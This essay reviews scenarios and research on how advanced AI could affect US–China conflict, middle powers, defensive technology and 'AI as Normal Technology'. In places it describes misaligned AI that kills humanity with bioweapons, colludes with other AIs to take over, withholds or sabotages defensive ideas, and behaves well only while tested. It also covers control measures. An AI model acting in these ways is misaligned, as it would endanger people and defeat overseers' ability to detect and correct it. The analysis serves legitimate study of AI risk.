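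In Hot War, China invades Taiwan a month later. Both sides have automated much of their command, so retaliation begins within seconds. When China starts to lose, it strikes data centres in the United States that support American forces. The United States hits data centres in China and warns that it will treat any further attack on American data centres as a nuclear first strike. The story ends without a deal or a mediator.

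AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives reasons to doubt that any government would let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but argues that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines could make human leaders more likely to go to war. Hot War fits this account because automated conventional attacks bring the two presidents to the edge of nuclear war.

In Multipolar World, China blockades Taiwan instead of invading. The United States gives China 72 hours to withdraw. China threatens to use nuclear weapons, and the American president offers concessions. Both countries pause some military AI programmes. China lifts tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals, and the United States promises not to add export restrictions on AI hardware or attack Chinese infrastructure.

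Neither side can verify that the other is keeping the truce, so the EU and several neutral countries organise inspections of data centres and chip factories. The inspectors struggle to distinguish ordinary customer use from secret training, so governments severely restrict commercial AI. Accusations, cyberattacks and threats continue, but neither side will go to war over evidence it cannot confirm. After each crisis the inspectors gain more authority. The EU then argues that it cannot monitor AI it does not understand, and wins permission to build its own under American and Chinese supervision. By late 2029 there are three blocs, all hoping that tamper-proof chips will arrive within two years.

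Nothing earlier in the story determines whether China invades or blockades. Özcan and colleagues first assumed an arms race would lead to acute conflict, then added a lasting stand-off after experts suggested it. The blockade at least gives the two governments three days to bargain.

The United States refuses a pause because it cannot verify one, then accepts a truce it cannot verify only a month later, when refusing has become much more dangerous. Poor verification therefore need not prevent a deal, although in this case it took a nuclear crisis to reach one. Europe becomes a third power as a result of the truce, so the story does not show that a third power would have prevented the crisis.

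### What foreign policy experts expect

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey that bears on whether advanced AI capabilities are likely to spread. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 16 June 2026, recruiting its own members and those of an international network of foreign policy institutes. It received responses from 362 people, 237 of whom responded to every section. Among those who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, but only 39% rated their knowledge of the technical side of AI that highly.

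CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked respondents to place the world of 2035 on two scales from 0 to 100. The first was for the number of actors able to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI of the time, and ran from two or three to dozens. The second ran from common, enforced rules to a separate framework in each major country.

On the first scale, 46% of respondents expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. These figures count everyone on each side of the midpoint, so not all of the 54% necessarily expect dozens of builders, but only 10% of respondents answered between 40 and 60. More than 80% expected fragmented rules.

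Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that the split reflects disagreement over whether better AI will continue to require more compute, which would limit it to the few who can afford to build it, or whether new methods will make it cheap enough for many to build.

The majority expecting diffusion also depends on the oldest respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50–64 and 61% of those aged 35–49. About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration.

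CFR also asked what certain events would change if they happened within three years:

| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on international rules |
|---|---|---|
| US–China conflict or acute crisis | 53% expect more concentration | 53% expect more fragmentation |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect more concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence |
| Serious AI accident | Over 60% expect more concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence |
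| Open model that matches the frontier | Over 65% expect more diffusion | — |

These answers concern the effects of each event, not its likelihood. Brandt and Segal think a conflict might lead both governments to invest more and guard their advances more closely, as they do in Arms Race. They suggest that respondents who expected a treaty to concentrate AI were thinking of nuclear arms control, which limits how many states have the weapons. A treaty's effect on concentration depends on whom it allows to build AI. The treaty in Licensed Utopia similarly limits licences to a few companies, but the truce in Multipolar World creates a new AI power.

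Respondents most often chose a US–China agreement as the likely source of any binding multilateral framework. If they are right, most countries would be joining a deal that the US and China had designed.

### Can middle powers catch up?

Middle powers such as the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states have substantial resources but are far behind the two leaders in AI. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) argues that the industry could nevertheless become multipolar and fragmented.

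Chatham House argues that governments that no longer trust foreign suppliers will spend more on defence and buy AI at home, even when better AI is available abroad. Military orders give local companies the money and scale to compete in civilian markets, as Cold War contracts did for Silicon Valley. As AI companies work more closely with their own countries' armed forces, other countries trust them less and try harder to become independent. A fall in AI share prices could also help the middle powers by moving investment from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones. Chatham House calls its conclusions speculative and does not examine how well military AI works in battle.

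Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* sets out the opposing case. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. If better models continue to need enormous amounts of compute, energy and money, and if AI also speeds up its own development, the gap will widen and the middle powers will never catch up.

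Both arguments could be right, because Chatham House distinguishes the race to build the best AI from the races to spread it through the economy and find uses for it. Defence spending can help a middle power in the last two. Whether this makes the country safer depends on where military power comes from. Good, cheap drones could inflict heavy losses on an invader, but would not protect the country from a state whose superintelligence could disable its defences. The country's safety also depends on how easily others can copy a breakthrough. This is one of the uncertainties behind the eight "AI worlds" of Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, which Observatorio Global UDLAP summarises.

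In Özcan and colleagues' scenarios, dependence on American technology leaves Europe open to political pressure. In Silicon Blackmail, three American companies threaten to reduce their services in Europe or leave, and the EU weakens its data protection plans. In Arms Race, the United States stops European companies from selling chipmaking equipment to China without warning the EU, then threatens to withdraw its AI products when Europe objects. The middle powers have the most influence when both great powers need a mediator or an inspector, a role that does not require the best AI.

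Some of these governments are planning for a world they do not control. In the British government's Take-Off scenario, quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, the United States controls access to the best AI and China is close behind. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the work behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

### Is one winner more dangerous than many?

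*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, challenges the common view that a single AI project would be safer. Several rival states already have weapons that could destroy civilisation, and just believing that one project is about to take over the world may lead them to attack before it succeeds. A single project is also an obvious target for theft and extortion, and one bad accident could affect everyone. The Foresight Institute funds decentralised AI technology, so it has an interest in the question, but the essay claims only that people have neglected the multipolar option.

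Fear of a single winner can also cause harm without leading to an attack. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that a government might deploy AI it knows to be unsafe because it fears losing the AI race to its rival even more.

In Arms Race, fear of American dominance drives China's moves against Taiwan, which supports the essay's argument. But having more countries with advanced AI would reduce that fear only if they were close enough to the leader in capability to resist it. Spreading AI could itself provoke an attack, because, as Burdette and Demelash argued, a state may be more willing to fight to keep a monopoly than to prevent one.

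More projects also mean more chances for a catastrophic accident. If each project independently had a 1% chance of one each year, the yearly chance of at least one accident would be about 2% with two projects and about 18% with 20. The real risks are unknown. Small projects may be less dangerous because their AI is weaker, or more dangerous because they spend less on safety.

Misuse of advanced AI is harder to contain when people can download it. In Take-off, the Chinese company UnboundAI publishes two versions of its superintelligent agent Sage, partly because it fears American dominance. Terrorists then use a copy without safeguards to design a virus, which they release at an airport. Intelligence agencies with superintelligent AI detect the plot, and cancelled flights and a lockdown prevent an epidemic, though a few travellers die. The defenders succeed because they also have strong AI,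 which resembles Vitalik Buterin's argument for spreading defensive technology.

Verification also gets harder, because a treaty with more signatories has more chances to fail and because inspectors who visit a state's data centres still cannot inspect every computer that might hold a downloaded model.

Licensed Utopia offers a compromise in which only a few companies build the most advanced AI, but many countries share the revenue and vote on its limits. This could make a single winner less frightening without giving everyone the weights. But it does little for countries outside the treaty, and in the scenario one of them tries to steal a licensed company's weights in 2032. The theft fails, but investigators discover that blackmailers had already forced two researchers to reveal key ideas.

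## Can defences keep up when many actors hold powerful AI?

In AI 2027's race ending, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and nobody can stop it. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argues that this ending is much less likely if other people and countries also have strong AI and use it to protect themselves. He expects superintelligence later than 2027, but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Cancer and ageing have been cured by 2029 in the same scenario, so he thinks protection against disease should have improved too.

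### How the balance of attack and defence affects war

The balance of attack and defence is the ratio of the cost of an attack to the cost of stopping it. Suppose an attacker must spend $3 to overcome each $1 of defence. A country that spends everything on defence can then hold off a rival with up to three times its resources. If $1 of attack instead overcomes $3 of defence, even a much weaker rival is dangerous.

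When attack is cheap, a state can gain a lot by striking first. In Fearon's bargaining model, suppose state A wins a war with probability pF if it attacks first and pS if its rival B does. War costs A and B shares cA and cB of the stake. A will refuse any share below pF − cA, and B will refuse to give A more than pS + cB. A peaceful division therefore exists only if

pF − pS ≤ cA + cB.

If war costs each side 10% of the stake, the right-hand side is 0.2. A deal is possible if attacking first raises A's chance of winning from 45% to 55%. If attacking first raises it from 30% to 70%, no division satisfies both states, and each has a reason to attack before the other does.

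States most need an agreement when attacking takes few resources, but that is also when an agreement is hardest to keep, because a small hidden force could be enough to win. Where defence is strong, a state can protect itself without other states' consent and can tolerate some cheating.

Rivals also need to recognise that a defence is not preparation for an attack. A commenter on *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, paraphrasing the engineer Eric Drexler, notes that defensive build-ups have usually been hard to tell from offensive ones, and that better verification could help. Air filters threaten nobody, but a missile shield like China's in Dean's slow branch threatens rivals because its owner can attack without fearing retaliation.

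Whether defences can keep up also depends on how fast AI progresses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that if every AI grows exponentially, the existing ratios of power stay the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden leap that only one developer has found. If a country is three months behind the leader on the same path, the leader is 1.2 times as strong when power doubles every year and eight times as strong when it doubles every month. A three-to-one advantage for defence would protect the follower only in the first case.

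### Biological attack

Buterin would combine several kinds of protection against airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would clean indoor air. With automatic tests, people would learn within hours that they were infected, and genetic sequencing of samples from the environment would detect viruses nobody had seen before. New, locally made treatments would strengthen people's immune systems.

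He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, early quarantine threefold and stronger immunity 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles would infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would lower that to between 0.7 and 1. An outbreak dies out when the number is below 1, so the claim holds except at the top of that range.

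It holds only if the equipment is almost everywhere, though. If a fifth of transmission happens in places without clean air, the fourfold cut shrinks to 2.5-fold and the total reduction to about 11-fold. A disease that would otherwise pass from each person to 15 others would still pass to 1.3 others on average, so it would keep spreading.

An AI could also design a pathogen to get past these defences. Buterin expects sequencing to catch even a combination of several pathogens, but he accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. He thinks a high chance that the attack would partly fail is enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose.

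This kind of deterrence works less well on an AI that expects to lose its position anyway. In Veld's scenario, two misaligned AIs are willing to fight even with about a 10% chance of winning, because they will soon be weaker.

Buterin admits that many of these measures would be unrealistic to carry out quickly in today's world. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

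### Cyberattack

Many security professionals think software will always have flaws for attackers to find, but Buterin believes defence wins in the long run. If everyone has AI that is excellent at finding bugs, developers can run it on their own code and fix them before release. AI can also help with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

He expects some bugs to survive, either because people cannot state precisely what they want or because nobody considers the software important enough to secure. He thinks neither kind would affect the systems that keep people alive. He also wants manufacturers to design critical hardware so that others can verify it.

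His evidence is thin. He extrapolates a falling rate of bugs per 1,000 lines of code from a survey that was compiled by an AI tool and assumes top-quality security techniques. He also points to the growing use of sandboxing, which isolates a program so that a flaw in it does less damage. In the short term, he expects attackers to find many bugs if they alone have the best AI.

By autumn 2026, attackers and defenders both had capable AI, and defenders had made progress. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on a speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, though Horne feared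 an unprecedented rise in incidents.

Three weeks after Horne's speech, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had used cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although later tools might be stealthier. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames organisations that have bought "tech on the cheap".

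This evidence does not refute Buterin's long-run claim, but the transition looks harder than he suggests. He concentrates on whether developers can find their bugs before attackers do, but many organisations are vulnerable because they have not taken basic precautions. Proving a program correct does not help if someone has left its access key exposed. Giving defenders the same AI as attackers is therefore not enough if the defenders are slower to use it. None of these attackers had a superintelligence, so the evidence cannot show whether defences would hold against one.

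### Persuasion

An AI would not have to overcome any defences if it could persuade people not to build them. To protect against this, Buterin suggests a more fragmented internet, which no single AI could easily dominate, and personal AIs that run on their owners' devices, are loyal to them and point out attempts at manipulation. A person targeted by a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable than the persuader.

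He doubts that everyone could have such an assistant soon, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the main decisions. His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. Detecting a scam is much easier than judging advice from something far more intelligent than the people it advises, so the app is very weak evidence.

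The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would build these defences in time. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), which reposts Buterin's essay with replies, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. People knew of many reasons to want one, but the delusions appeared before anyone had built it.

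### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo mainly objects that nobody trustworthy would be in a position to build these defences. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028. In the race ending, the AIs that could design better filters and sensors all work for the two misaligned projects. Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that these AIs could produce poor versions of any defence that threatened their plans.

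Tom Davidson thought OpenBrain's staff might catch the AI withholding ideas for defensive technology. The staff could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have grounds for suspicion and could train the AI not to withhold ideas.

Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what the omission meant. He argued that outside experts could list ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, and that OpenAI's failure to adopt them would not convince everyone that it had bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden answered that OpenBrain's staff have much more power over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI, but he expects its leaders to trust it.

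They also disagree about how close a rival would have to be. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind would lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that. Davidson thinks a six-month gap might not matter, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. He could be right if factories and robots multiply slowly, but probably not if they double every month, as in Dean's slow branch.

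Even good defences might only delay defeat. Kokotajlo gives the example of France, which could protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still lose to a huge robot army built in the United States and China. Buterin responds that physical security should stay under local control, so that no single AI commands every force. Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than AI 2027's sudden massacre, and that a longer timeline would leave more room for defences.

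Several AIs help less if all of them are misaligned, because they could overthrow humanity together and divide what they gained. Davidson thinks one of them might prefer to betray the others to humans, who could offer it a deal backed by law. Thane Ruthenis doubts that people could enforce a deal with a superintelligence. Finnveden favours trying such offers but thinks humans would probably fail to make a generous enough one, even if it would prevent a takeover.

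### Spread AI widely or help one side win?

If defence can keep up, spreading capable AI is safer than helping a favoured company or country win, because others could resist if the leader's AI turned out to be misaligned. Buterin therefore thinks racing to beat China is dangerous. He is also wary of blanket opposition to open-weight models and supports public efforts to give more people access to AI.

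If attackers have the advantage over defenders, spreading AI gives more people the means to cause a disaster that nobody can stop. It may then be safer to restrict the technology to a few closely supervised projects, although rivals would still have reason to fear whoever ran them. The answer could differ from one technology to another. Giving everyone better air filters carries little risk, but an AI that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. The attackers of autumn 2026 were already using open models.

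Buterin does not want to speed up the most advanced AI, even if it is developed openly. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less dangerous still in 30. To slow it down, he suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Secure hardware would make cyberattacks harder and could help governments verify the treaty. He sees projects close to the military as the main source of risk and fears that governments would try to exempt them.

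He wants defences that "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves. He says that in a world without a single dominant power, universal surveillance would not work, and a powerful AI could turn it against the people it was supposed to protect. Kokotajlo also prefers to protect potential victims directly where possible. But societies catch murderers because they cannot make everyone impossible to kill, and he thinks the most powerful AIs have to be aligned whatever other defences exist.

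The two men are closer on policy than on how AI 2027 should end. Kokotajlo agrees that building one dominant AI is not the only option and that hostility to open-source AI carries risks. He wants governments to regulate AGI together, and thinks this could work even though he believes attack generally beats defence.

### Defensive acceleration and the AI Pathways

Buterin's response to AI 2027 is part of a wider programme. Fortune (2023) described his November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but worried that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity or permanently take away its power. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls his alternative "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Developers would speed up protective technologies more than harmful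 ones, without putting a central authority in charge of everyone's safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, also favour policies that make society more resilient.

The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways describes two imagined futures up to 2035, one of them based on defensive acceleration. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing Buterin and many others. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers them as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents them as alternatives to the race towards AGI. The two futures therefore address conflict mainly by removing the race that causes it in AI 2027, and each would change the reasons for war differently.

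In the Tool AI Pathway, people build powerful systems that have little ability to act on their own. A state would have less reason for a preventive attack if it did not expect its rival's AI to become a superintelligence, but it would still need to know that the rival was not secretly building one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements*, Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the scenario, argues for access limits, legal liability and international cooperation. Discussing the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, Foresight Institute staff said people had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution to give society time to prepare for AGI. States could again fear a rival's superintelligence once anyone decided that the interim period was over.

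The d/acc Pathway relies less on rivals' restraint. In its scenario, communities have local supplies of food and energy, including solar power and batteries that keep working when the national grid fails. Attacks on central infrastructure would do less damage, so an attacker would gain less from them. But only rich communities can afford several days of backup power in this scenario, and poorer ones remain vulnerable. One reader thought batteries were still far too expensive for that much storage. If so, most communities would remain easy targets.

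## What happens if AI is a normal technology?

If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, no country wins the AI race outright, so rivals have little reason to attack the leader to stop it from winning. States could still go to war for other reasons, with AI among their weapons. These conclusions follow from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, although the essay says little about war and leaves military AI out of its analysis.

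AI 2027 and most of its alternatives assume that superintelligence is coming and differ over when it arrives and who controls it. Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They expect AI to advance far beyond its 2025 level, but think people can stay in control of it and that the economy will change gradually.

### Not a reply to AI 2027

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay on 14 April 2025, eleven days after AI 2027 came out. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call the timing pure coincidence in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, because the date depended on a symposium the institute was holding. Their essay argued against a much older body of writing about superintelligence.

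Others soon paired the two texts. Prospect magazine contrasted the essay with Kokotajlo's warnings, and MacKenzie announced in *Live Debate* a public debate between Kapoor and Lifland on 6 May 2025.

The word "normal" has caused some confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful, general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, not that it will matter little. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the name doesn't fit a future Narayanan himself has described, in which company heads leave most big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point about the name, saying in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

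### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects on society into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Second, companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Third, early adopters learn to do things with the product, such as building simple apps. Finally, organisations, habits and laws adapt to it. The examples come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

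Even the invention of new AI methods has limits, because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, on which all of today's leading models depend. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But they don't rely on this point, because they intend their argument to hold however fast the methods improve.

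AI products develop more slowly than AI capabilities because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. The process took over two decades because developers could not let cars make mistakes on real roads as often as AlphaZero did on a board. Testing can also mislead. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

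Access to a product is also a poor guide to how much people use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

The last stage can take the longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

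Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why one slow stage matters. If AI makes a share f of a process s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times faster. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three in the laboratory and seven in trials and approval. AI that did the laboratory work 100 times faster would cut the total to about seven years, making the whole process only 1.4 times faster. Even better AI would save almost no more time unless the trials also became faster.

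Much therefore depends on how large f is and whether AI can increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow parts are mostly outside the technology, in law, habit and the time that experiments on people take. The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and also rejects the claim that progress in AI itself has strict speed limits.

### Capability, power and control

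Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. In the usual account of how humans lose control, AI becomes more capable, then more powerful, and then acts against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop a capable AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

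Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI can be much more capable than people who also have AI to help them. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much in it. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, since a superhuman persuader could get past many safeguards that depend on people.

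Discussions of control, in their view, dwell too much on two extremes. At one, people trust the AI's own values. At the other, a human approves every action, which is so slow that approval becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. Engineers have many methods in between:

- Auditors can test a system before anyone deploys it and again at intervals.
- A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. American regulators introduced these in financial markets after a sudden crash in 2010.
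- Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires.
- Designers can make important actions reversible, or have a simpler and more dependable AI supervise a cleverer one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that an AI would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone gave it major ones, so a system that took its orders too literally would fail early. This is a good argument about a clumsy AI, but a weaker one about an AI like Agent-4, which behaves well for as long as it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

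### Races between companies and between countries

Narayanan and Kapoor define an AI arms race as a contest in which rivals deploy increasingly powerful AI without enough oversight, so that careless competitors beat careful ones. They call this an old problem.

American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety. They could do this because other people bore the harm from accidents, and because customers could not easily tell a safe product from a dangerous one. They stopped when governments made them pay for the harm or meet safety standards.

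Caution seems to have been profitable for self-driving car companies. Waymo, which deployed its cars slowly, leads the market. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which was notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason for these results, though four companies (the other is Tesla) are a small sample. They describe the opposite pattern in social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds chosen by algorithm and regulators did little, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. A race between AI companies should therefore be easiest to stop where an accident can be traced to one product.

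Countries have less reason than companies to race in this way, because most of the accidents caused by unsafe AI happen in the country that deploys it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI to nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and fear of accidents turned the public in many countries against nuclear power. Talk of a race with China did not stop American politicians from regulating AI either. State legislators introduced about 700 bills on it in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a government locked in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. The United States and China were competing to develop the best models, but they were not rushing to deploy them carelessly.

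This argument is narrower than its conclusion. It covers accidents with civilian AI, but not cyberattacks on other countries or military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor exclude because so much of the evidence is classified. In their own analogy, military AI corresponds to nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power, so one would expect a race there.

### Why a lead would not last

The US–China contest matters in the way AI 2027 supposes only if the winner can keep its lead. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt anyone could. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, a rich state can easily afford to train a leading model, and better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the price. An article on the legal website Lawfare makes the same case, calling knowledge "leaky". It adds that an AI arms race has no end point unless the leader conquers a peaceful competitor before that competitor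 catches up.

Even Scott Alexander agrees that if AI resembled earlier technologies, countries would not be in a race to build it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he gives the car and the computer as examples. Some inventors became rich and some cities became industrial centres, but every developed country now has both, and the balance of power hardly changed. His exceptions are particular military technologies in wartime.

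A contributor to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese companies to follow closely even if an American one reaches superintelligence first, much as the United States failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The writer allows for one exception, a lead that is decisive immediately, and AI 2027's case rests entirely on that exception. Leaks within six months protect the trailing country only if the leader cannot do anything decisive before then, so the argument from leaks depends on the argument that adoption will be slow.

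On this view, a country's strength relative to others would depend on how well it uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in their ability to spread new technology through their economies, and that this strongly affects their power.

### What follows for war and for agreements

In Fearon's model, large and sudden shifts in power are the main danger, and slow diffusion of AI makes them unlikely. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one uses AI so much better that it grows one percentage point faster each year. After 20 years, its economy is 22% larger than the other's. If its chance of winning a war matched its share of their combined output, that chance would have risen from 50% to 55%.

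If this shift is spread evenly, it comes to a quarter of a percentage point a year. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of war equal to two years of the whole stake, Fearon's condition for attack is never met, whatever the initial odds of victory. The rising state can always offer its rival enough to make waiting worthwhile.

Governments would also not need a grand bargain like those that end AI 2027 and Veld's scenario. Nobody would be about to gain control of the world or of outer space, so governments would not have to negotiate how to divide it or rely on a treaty holding perfectly. They could instead make narrow agreements, such as on reporting accidents or keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, and could survive the failure of any one of them.

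If AI is a normal technology, the danger of a sudden, overwhelming lead goes away, but the ordinary causes of war remain. China's claim to Taiwan, for example, does not depend on AI. Normal technologies can also make wars larger and more destructive, as railways and the internal combustion engine did. Even gradual change can create a motive for preventive attack. The Russian growth that worried German leaders in 1914 took years and came from ordinary industry.

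### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, through controls on chip exports, licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it with few exceptions. They favour resilience. Following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, they define resilience as the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning.

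Their objection is partly practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread. Criminals will ignore a licensing law, and inspecting large data centres helps only while training a dangerous model requires one. As training costs fall, governments would have to watch more and more people for the same effect.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation makes accidents and attacks worse. If thousands of products depend on a few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows. Only employees of the few companies with the best models could study those models closely enough to make them safer. And a country that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if somebody stole or published the weights.

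Safeguards inside the model cannot replace defences outside it, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model does not have. A criminal planning a phishing attack and a marketing department may both ask for a persuasive email. Filtering email and protecting accounts is more useful. Similarly, laboratories that sell genetic material can screen their orders. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Buterin, expect AI to improve this kind of defence.

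Their programme has four parts:

- Governments should strengthen democracy in general, including a free press and fair labour markets.
- They should build the ability to respond, by hiring technical experts, paying for research on risks and requiring developers to disclose more.
- They should prepare defences that help in any future, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.
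- They should promote competition, open models and a variety of regulators.

Only the last part is a gamble, because open models could make a superintelligence harder to contain if one arrived, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. They argue that a compromise with people who fear superintelligence would not work, because one side wants AI in few hands and the other wants it in many. They also don't think multiplying probabilities can settle the matter, since estimates of the risk from AI vary by orders of magnitude and rest on personal judgement.

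This advice counts against US controls on chip exports to China, because the essay lists export controls among the nonproliferation measures. If a lead cannot last, the controls add little safety and give China a grievance. But if AI 2027 is right about takeoff, delaying China by a few months might matter more than almost any grievance the controls cause.

### Where the two sides agree

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that there is hardly any middle ground between their essay and AI 2027. Each gives a consistent account of how technology affects society, and a mix of the two may contradict itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about everything. When AI 2027's team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, partly because Kokotajlo's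 2021 forecasts were very accurate about the technology but mostly not about its social effects.

The two sides agreed more about the near future. In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, of AI 2027, attended a workshop whose participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the resulting joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on 12 November. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed for AI 2027.

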